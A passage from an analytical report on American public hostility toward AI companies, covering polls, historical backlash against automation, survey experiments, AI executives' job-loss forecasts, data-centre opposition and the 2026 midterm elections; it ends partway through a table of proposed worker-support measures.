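Many people also believe AI has already hurt them or someone close to them. Berkowitz cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. That could happen even if only a small share of young adults had lost jobs. If each young adult had 50 friends and would hear about any of them losing a job to AI, and the losses fell at random, a quarter of young adults would know somebody affected once about 0.6% of them had lost a job. Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, for the same reasons that the layoff figures are hard to interpret.

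Verasight also found that a quarter of adults said AI companies had made their personal finances worse, while 12% said better and 63% saw no effect. That is many times more people than any estimate of how many AI has displaced, so most of them must have been thinking of something other than losing a job to AI, or expressing a general dislike.

### Distrust of the companies

In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report the same share for August 2024. Distrust of the companies was already widespread then, and it did not grow despite the layoff announcements in between. It has become more partisan, however. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in 2024, but now 65% of Democrats lack confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans.

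Gallup reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it doesn't measure trust in AI companies specifically.

People give harsher answers when pollsters ask about the developers' motives. In CBS's May poll, 78% said AI companies aim to replace workers, and 78% said the companies aim to give themselves more power. Verasight found that 9% thought the companies' proposals for regulating AI were mainly meant to protect the public, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 33% were not sure.

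Verasight also asked whether various kinds of companies do more good than harm. The remaining respondents said the good and harm were about equal.

| Type of company | More good (%) | More harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38 | 20 |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 35 | 31 |
| AI companies | 27 | 37 |
| Oil and gas companies | 25 | 40 |
| Social media companies | 16 | 51 |
| Casinos | 10 | 60 |
| Tobacco companies | 7 | 75 |

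By this measure, the public thinks slightly better of AI companies than of oil companies, and much better of them than of social media. The United States has not nationalised its tobacco industry, so a bad reputation is not enough to bring about a takeover.

Polls that name a particular AI developer mostly show that people know little about it. During a dispute between the government and Anthropic, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presents this as a two-to-one verdict against the company, but that ratio covers only the 44% who gave an opinion. Only about half of the sample had heard of Anthropic's model Claude, while 90% had heard of ChatGPT. Asked who should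 generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

Despite support for the government's authority, 67% of people in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, more than distrusted the companies. Between 2024 and 2026, this share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that time, so people are probably judging who is in office as much as what the government can do. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and 67% of adults disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of it.

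In a June Fox News poll, 52% of voters said big technology companies were a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% chose government. In 2019, 58% had chosen government and 35% technology companies.

### Whether people who use AI dislike it less

One objection is that people keep using AI even though they say they dislike it. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in August 2024. The 2024 survey asked whether people had *ever* used one, while the 2026 survey asked whether they ever *do*. The 2026 question is slightly stricter, so the real rise is probably a bit larger.

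Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that heavy users of AI are less negative about it than light users and non-users, though part of this difference must come from people who already liked AI choosing to use it. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, cites Pew figures showing that adults under 30 use chatbots the most, at 66%, and are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, at 48%. Young adults are probably more negative for some reason other than their use of AI, and despite using it more.

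People also have mixed views on whether AI is good for them personally. Half of Verasight's respondents agreed that AI had made their daily lives easier, and 41% that it was having a positive effect on society. Pew's respondents were gloomier about the next 20 years, with 23% expecting a positive effect on themselves and 31% a negative one, compared with 16% and 40% for society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar gap in October 2025, when 48.6% of 2,519 adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% for the average American. These answers are consistent with people finding AI convenient now but fearing its future effects.

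Regular users might object if the government banned chatbots or made them worse, but they have less reason to care who owns the companies that make them. Governments in many countries own railways and water companies that people use every day.

### Government ownership and the effect of wording

In the Wall Street Journal's September poll, 62% of registered voters favoured federal ownership stakes in private companies. Two months earlier, 19% of the 1,000 registered voters CNBC polled said it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, Wilkins reported in *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*. Support surely did not rise 43 points over the summer, so much of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked.

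The table shows the CNBC result alongside two questions from an August 2025 Napolitan News Service survey and two versions of a Verasight question. Verasight showed each version to a random half of its sample.

| Date | What people judged | For (%) | Against (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Intel giving the government 10% of its stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants | 43 | 38 | 19 |
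| August 2025 | Whether a "significant ownership stake in a private company" is appropriate for the government | 23 | 56 | 20 |
| June 2026 | "A Senator's" bill making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public | 69 | 32 | Not offered |
| June 2026 | The same bill, attributed to Bernie Sanders | 64 | 36 | Not offered |
| July 2026 | Whether federal ownership of part of American companies is appropriate | 19 | 49 | 32 |

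Verasight gave people no way to say they were unsure, which inflates the figures for both sides. But that cannot explain the whole gap, because support in the CNBC poll would have reached only 51% even if every undecided voter had said yes.

People seem to like particular deals more than the principle of government stakes in companies. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), the share who favoured the Intel deal was 20 points higher than the share who thought such stakes appropriate, though the same people answered both questions. Asked what should happen next, 43% wanted the government to sell the stock as quickly as possible, and 32% wanted it to keep the stock to influence the company. Justifying the deal by competition with China may also increase support. The Washington Times (2025) reported that PUP Research, which polled 600 people that month, saw bipartisan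 support for the administration's action and for its efforts "to level the playing field with China".

It also matters who pays and who receives the shares. Under the Sanders bill, the companies hand over stock, and the owner is "the American public" instead of the federal government. Gallup's *Most Disapprove of Majority Government Ownership of GM*, from June 2009, found that 55% disapproved of the government investing $50 billion to become the majority owner of General Motors. Taxpayers were paying then, so the two results do not necessarily mean that Americans have become more supportive of state ownership.

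Support for Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the AI companies was 5 points lower when the survey named him. That difference could be chance, because each half of the sample had only about 845 people. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, which is still high for a socialist senator's plan, although some of those supporters may have picked an answer only because the survey required one.

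Most of these questions concern shares, and few concern running a company. The poll in People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) comes closest to full nationalisation. The article's author, who supports public ownership, commissioned the September poll, which asked Democratic voters about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. A supermajority backed it for healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority for railways. For AI, far more supported it than opposed it, but the article does not claim a majority. Support among all voters is presumably lower, since few Americans trust the government even to regulate AI.

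## Whether losing work to machines turns people against the firms responsible

Machines that replace workers have caused riots and may have helped to swing a presidential election, but most of the anger has been directed at people other than the machines' makers. English farm labourers in 1830 attacked the farmers who used threshing machines. Almost two centuries later, workers whose jobs were threatened by robots moved towards politicians who promised to restrict trade and immigration. AI developers may be easier to blame than robot makers, because people know them by name and the head of one has repeatedly forecast mass job losses. But experiments that warn people about AI and jobs have moved opinion only a little, and have not clearly turned it against the companies.

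A lost job makes a worker hostile to an AI developer only if the worker notices that work has disappeared, attributes this to AI, and holds the developer responsible instead of the employer, foreigners or the government. That hostility makes a takeover more likely only if the worker also wants the state to intervene in the company.

### Whether people know that a machine took their work

Many people who lose a job cannot tell whether AI was the reason. In summer 2025, Verasight surveyed 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year. According to its report, *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 13% thought AI had replaced them or reduced the need for their role, while 73% thought it had nothing to do with their job loss. A year later, 53% of 1,000 workers who had gone through a layoff in the past two years believed that AI or automation had contributed, according to CPA Practice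 Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026). The increase is not a reliable trend, because Verasight's sample was tiny and the later survey came from Resume Genius, which sells résumé software. Only 22% in the later survey had heard from their employer that AI was involved, so more than half of those who blamed AI had to infer its role.

People could blame an AI developer for job losses its products did not cause. They could also fail to blame it when its products lead employers to hire fewer people, because nobody is laid off and looking for a cause.

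People with the least secure jobs are not the most likely to think AI is affecting their work. *It's You, Not Me* (Akana 2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that scored how far people agreed that AI was affecting their own job or career. A positive score means that more people agreed than disagreed. Executives scored +5.1 and people in information, professional and business services +7.0, while retail and sales workers scored −30.2 and construction workers −41.3. Some executives who agreed may have meant that AI was helping them.

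### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

About 3,000 riots broke out in the English countryside between the summers of 1830 and 1832, the largest wave of unrest there since 1700, according to two economists quoted in Conversable Economist (2019). Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had been the main winter work in farming villages. A machine driven by horses or water could do in weeks the work that had kept labourers busy for months.

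Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used records of where farmers had threshing machines and found more riots in those places. That alone could mislead, because the farmers who bought machines may already have been on bad terms with their labourers. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop the machines mainly threshed, so parishes with more of it adopted more machines for a reason that had little to do with the mood of the labourers. By this comparison, the machines were still an important cause of the riots. The method would fail if heavy soil made labourers poorer or angrier in some other way, for example by tying a village to a single crop.

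There was less rioting where labourers could find other work. The machines did more harm where enclosure, the fencing of common land into private farms, had already made people poor. Voth told the American Economic Association that the rioting was a little like a wildfire, because somebody will always throw a match but the forest has to be dry. If people react to AI the same way, a given number of lost jobs would cause much more anger in a recession than in 2026, when few Americans are claiming unemployment benefits.

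The rioters burned farmhouses, sent threatening letters to landlords and to the farmers who used the machines, and drove out overseers of the poor, the officials who ran parish relief. The nearest equivalents today would be an insurance company that replaces claims staff with an AI model, and perhaps the benefits office, rather than the model's developer.

In an earlier version of their study, *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that for decades after the riots, farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly and inventors there patented at a lower rate.

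### Robots and recent elections

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared American local labour markets and found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where robots had spread more, after allowing for offshoring and competition from imports. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other small effects could also have changed the result. The study compares places, so it does not show whether displaced workers or their neighbours changed their votes.

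Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, looked at individuals instead. A person's current job can be a misleading measure of their exposure to automation, because it may itself be a result of automation. For example, a welder who lost his job to robots and became a security guard would be counted as safe. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held in the labour market as it was before automation. They combined this with how easily machines could do the work in those occupations and how fast the country was adopting robots that year.

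In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people with higher scores on this measure were more likely to support radical-right parties. The link remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. In *We Were The Robots* (2019), the same researchers found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt they had less influence over politics.

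Stanig told PsyPost that the reaction probably went to the right partly because labour unions had declined, but the team was still collecting data to test this conjecture. If it is correct, displaced workers in places with strong unions would be more likely to direct their anger at companies.

Both studies measure support for parties or candidates, so neither can show what voters thought of the robot manufacturers, which most voters had probably never heard of.

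### Blaming trade and immigrants instead

In a 2016 national survey of American voters, workers at high risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favour restrictions on immigration (Wu 2022, *Misattributed blame?*). Wu argues that people discount the effect of technology and blame immigrants and workers abroad for harm caused by automation. Some of these workers may have been right about trade, though, because imports and robots often threatened the same factory jobs.

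Politicians can influence what people blame for job losses. In 2014 Republicans and Democrats had similar and strongly favourable views of free trade agreements. By 2017 and 2018, after a campaign in which Trump blamed trade for lost factories, more than two-thirds of Democrats but barely a third of Republicans viewed them favourably.

In three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the larger threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that Zhang's information changed what people believed about the risk of automation, but not which policies they wanted. Opposition to trade and immigration evidently doesn't depend much on what people know about the causes of job loss.

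Promising to protect workers from automation may also win fewer votes than promising to protect them from foreign competition. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Sophie Borwein and others in which candidates gained less from promising protection against automation than against offshoring. If that still holds, AI companies would fare better than trading partners did. But AI now has well-known owners, so voters who want a person to blame can blame them rather than foreigners.

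### Experiments on AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments on AI, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a statement in which an invented politician described the effects of AI and automation on jobs as good, bad or mixed and promised policies to match. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between these participants and those who read no statement.

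| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Mixed | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

Among respondents shown no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so a warning had limited room to raise that share. The warning did raise it, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, and only about 3% did so on the petition website.

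Among Americans, support for constraining big technology firms, through stricter regulation or breaking them up, rose by 3.0 points after the pessimistic statement, 2.5 points after the optimistic one and 5.6 points after the mixed one. Only the last increase is clearly distinguishable from zero. People who had read that AI would destroy jobs were therefore hardly more supportive of these constraints than people who had read that it would create jobs. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups.

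Warnings that AI is coming soon also have little effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, telling groups of them that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and giving another group no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable. Taken together, the warnings made people slightly more concerned about unemployment but did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

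Showing workers what AI can do in their own job may have more effect. In an unpublished 2025 experiment by Anelli, Colantone and others, described by Battiston and colleagues, people watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. This changed their views on automation taxes and AI regulation, but not on ordinary redistribution from rich to poor. Similarly, Haslberger and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing the technology down but not for compensating those who lost out. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians by Borwein and others, found that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt.

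Using AI can make people more favorable to it. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. The users did not become more afraid for their jobs. They grew more positive about AI and less supportive of government limits on it, but they also moved to the left on social policy. The researchers attribute this to people expecting to benefit themselves while worrying about others who would not. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, when most people did not, so they were probably keener on the technology than the public is now.

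People who expect AI to destroy jobs also seem to lose trust in the political system. Researchers including Christoph Fuchs at the University of Vienna analysed answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries, and found that those who thought AI replaced labour were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it created jobs. The researchers then had about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States read either that AI would replace workers or that it would create jobs. Those who read that it would replace workers trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage with the politics of AI. Because the experiments compared these two messages with each other, part of the gap may come from the job-creation message raising trust.

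*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was rigged, especially if they valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status and not mainly for the pay. The survey cannot show which belief came first, and pessimistic people may hold both. A fifth of workers said they would refuse to leave their job for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, so payments to displaced workers might not remove all of the anger.

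Lower trust in politics could make a government takeover more or less likely. It may help candidates who promise drastic action, but people who think the political system is rigged have little reason to want it to run OpenAI. They may be more comfortable with direct ownership by citizens. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which the most common answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should have an equal share. People could give that answer without being particularly hostile to the companies, and they may think equal ownership is fair whether or not they expect to lose their own jobs.

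### What AI leaders have forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has told the public several times that his company's products would put millions out of work, a warning that robot makers did not usually give about theirs. The forecasts in the table come from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*.

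| Date | What Amodei forecast |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
| 16 November 2025 | AI would first help and later replace junior staff in fields such as finance and consulting, with significant effects within one to five years, though the scale was hard to predict |
| January 2026 | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could leave a lasting underclass without work or on very low wages |
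| May 2026 | When AI does 90% of a job, people concentrate on the other 10% and produce perhaps ten times as much |
| June 2026 | Large and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", so governments should respond with measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income |

In September 2026 Anthropic also published three scenarios for the American job market, and in one of them a fifth of white-collar jobs disappear within four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

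Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is much less worried. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had not had a significant effect on the American labour market, and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Both could be right, since Amodei's May 2025 forecast runs until May 2030.

Other leaders have made narrower or more hopeful forecasts. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably have an AI that year capable of working as a mid-level engineer. Soon afterwards, the company announced plans to cut its workforce by 5%. OpenAI's Sam Altman has compared today's workers to lamplighters, whose trade disappeared but who would find modern prosperity unimaginable.

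Amodei told Axios that companies like Anthropic have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models, which the government would redistribute. Critics call his forecasts of job losses hype, and the forecasts do help sell software to employers, because a product that can replace half the junior staff is worth a lot of money. Whatever the motive, a politician who wants to blame AI companies for unemployment can quote one of their chief executives, and a company that has issued such warnings can hardly argue that the losses were unforeseen.

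Nobody has yet shown that these forecasts make people hostile to AI companies. The warnings in the experiments came from unnamed experts and an invented politician, not from anyone who profits from the product. Most people already think AI companies aim to replace workers, so warnings from the companies themselves could confirm that suspicion, but they could also make a company look more candid than its rivals.

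### Educated workers and the spread of anger

AI threatens different workers than robots do. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 Free Systems essay by a political scientist, lists programmers, customer service staff and data-entry clerks among the most exposed, and cooks and mechanics as hardly exposed. Five states account for about half of American use of Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. Graduates vote more than other people and are more likely to know a journalist or a legislator, so a few hundred thousand displaced office workers might get more attention than the same number of factory workers did.

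However, educated workers may not lose the most. The essay cites Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who point out that a complex job bundles many tasks, and AI may do most of them but not the whole job. A simpler job has fewer tasks, so it may disappear first even if each task is harder to automate. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable, and suggests that this may be why public opinion is unsettled. People who don't know whether they will lose work have less reason to organise against AI companies.

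The anger may still spread well beyond people who lose work. Voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so parents whose children cannot find a first job may react as strongly as people who have been laid off. That fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that warnings about AI changed what people wanted from politicians without making them think their own jobs were in greater danger.

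The essayist thinks Americans are anxious about AI but are not yet demanding that the government punish AI companies. He predicts that they will if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. He then expects demands for bans on AI in some sectors, much higher taxes and probably some intervention against the largest AI companies. He admits that the two-point threshold is arbitrary. He chose it because, after a rise of that size, the president's party has historically lost enough votes to lose a close election.

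A two-point rise from the 4% rate of November 2026 would bring unemployment to 6%, putting roughly 3.4 million more Americans out of work. That is about twenty times the rise that Goldman Sachs attributed to AI early in 2026. A recession could cause such a rise with little contribution from AI, but the surveys of laid-off workers suggest that many people would blame AI anyway.

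## How hostility becomes votes, local bans and bills

Hostility to an industry changes what governments do when enough people vote on it, or when opponents can influence a decision the industry depends on. Opponents of AI gained that kind of influence by opposing data centres, the buildings full of computers that developers use to train and run their models, because these need permits. People angry about lost jobs have no similar decision to contest, since an employer doesn't need a permit to replace a translator with software.

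### Why data centres became the target

A company that wants to build a large data centre usually needs zoning approval from a town or county, environmental permits from the state and a connection to the electricity grid. Governors appoint the regulators who oversee connections and power prices, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Opponents can stop or delay a project by persuading any one of these bodies. The industry has the advantage in Congress, where a law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so the industry can block a bill by prevailing at any one of these stages.

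Data centres are also one of the few parts of AI that people can see. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, says in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that they represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI, losing their jobs". The best evidence on motives gives little support to the idea that this fear drives the opposition. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents gave their reasons in their own words. It reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% utility bills. Job loss is not among the reasons listed, though some of those who expressed distrust may have had it in mind.

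AI data centers may also draw local opposition because they create few jobs. The economist Paul Krugman, in The National Memo's *One More Reason Why Americans Hate Oligarchs' AI*, points out that companies have rarely spent so much to employ so few. About two-thirds of the cost of a large training site goes on computing hardware, most of it imported, and the finished buildings need hardly any staff. A town council that would put up with noise from a car factory gets much less in return from a data center.

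### Projects that opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap Pro, a data service that counts only cancellations, found at least $260 billion of them in the first nine months of the year, half in the third quarter, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Developers eventually cancelled about half the projects that met local opposition.

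These totals exclude projects with undisclosed budgets, but include projects that might have failed anyway. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts of capacity for 2027–2030, but Rystad Energy, in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), expects them to add only 121 gigawatts, partly because many announcements are speculative. Meanwhile, capacity under construction grew by 48% between December and June.

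State governments began to act in the spring. The table's entries come from Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026), National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, Baumhardt's *Oregon Governor's Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*, KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) and Rystad Energy.

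| State | Action in 2026 | Limits and next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | The legislature passed a moratorium in April | Governor Janet Mills vetoed it |
| New York | Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits on 14 July for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more | The order spares applications that were already complete. Hochul chose it over a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold |
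| Texas | Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt on 3 August, pending an audit | The state environmental regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promises a new pause from 19 January |
| Oregon | Governor Tina Kotek told regulators in October to stop issuing environmental permits for new and expanded data centres | Lawmakers have drafted more than a dozen proposals for the session that starts in January |
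| New Mexico | Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to order a pause on her first day | Lawmakers are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months |

A moratorium quickly became more politically acceptable in New Mexico. When four Democratic legislators proposed one in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", but by September it was in Haaland's platform.

More than 500 local jurisdictions had already approved bans or moratoriums on data centres when voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on 3 November. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters chose restriction. Many measures were narrow, applying only to sites above 25 megawatts or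 lasting 180 days, but 11 Ohio municipalities banned data centres outright. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

These measures will probably hurt the frontier developers less than the vote counts suggest. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects still needs approval. The firm estimates that the promised Texas pause would delay about 3 gigawatts. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad Energy expects financial rules to matter more. Virginia will demand 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per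 megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Google can afford that more easily than a speculative builder. Owners of existing data centres may gain, since limits on new ones let them charge higher rents.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats took both chambers of Congress on 3 November and won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. However, the Associated Press's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* found that far more voters gave great weight to the cost of living and government corruption than to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly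 for Republican candidates.

There is some evidence that the issue moved votes. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But loyal Democrats may have picked up the view from their candidates, so it is hard to tell which came first. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who most favoured data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. However, the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, so AI probably added to a swing that would have happened without it.

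Politicians may draw a stronger lesson than the exit polls justify, and what they believe affects the bills they write. During Republican senator Jon Husted's race in Ohio, an internal memo from his party's campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). The memo predicted that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would not go near the next one, and he did lose. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent took a harder line, then endorsed one and won. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres and 12 support bans or moratoriums.

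Changing sides late did not always help. Abbott halted construction a year after calling Texas the "epicenter" of AI development, but he still lost. Hinojosa said the halt existed "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits.

### Election spending on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. NDTV Profit published their totals in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, when two races involving Leading the Future, one of the networks, were still undecided.

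| Network | Backers | Aim | Spending | Candidates for Congress elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Stricter oversight | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's clearest failure was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024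 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

The Bores race also caused trouble inside OpenAI, where employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, far more than the super PACs' combined $117 million. Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one.

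Both networks promote AI but disagree about regulation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the main dispute as whether one national set of rules should override the states' own laws. The election's largest AI-funded fight was therefore about the mildest of the five steps of state control, far short of a takeover.

### Divisions inside both parties

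The White House and a populist wing of the Republican Party disagree about AI. Trump wants data centres built faster and said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has used the programme *War Room* to attack AI companies for stealing copyrighted work, destroying jobs and concentrating power in the hands of a few unelected people. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers repeatedly tried to introduce bills constraining the industry over job losses and child safety, and that the White House rebuffed them each time. On 5 June, though, Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

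Republican senators responded to the data-centre issue with the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would require state utility commissions to hold hearings on charging data centres for their own power, but would not require them to adopt any standard, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Some Republicans have gone further on their own, including Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who came out for state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

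Democrats agree on making data centres pay for their electricity but disagree about most other AI policy. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill on 11 November to keep data centres off public land, and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan plans to revive a similar one that House Republicans blocked. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, wants the House to make protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" a top priority. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, stresses innovation and competitiveness.

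Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they would normally need to pass a law, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Majorities can still investigate without the president's consent, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

### Measures for people who lose work

Workers can sometimes limit automation through union contracts, without a law. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that lets writers refuse to use AI and bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024 and won limits on automated cargo handling. Both unions made their demands of employers, not of the companies that make the technology. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong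 to a union, so most office workers whose tasks AI can do have no such contract.

Politicians and executives have proposed several kinds of help that would leave the ownership of AI companies alone.

| Measure | Sponsor | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
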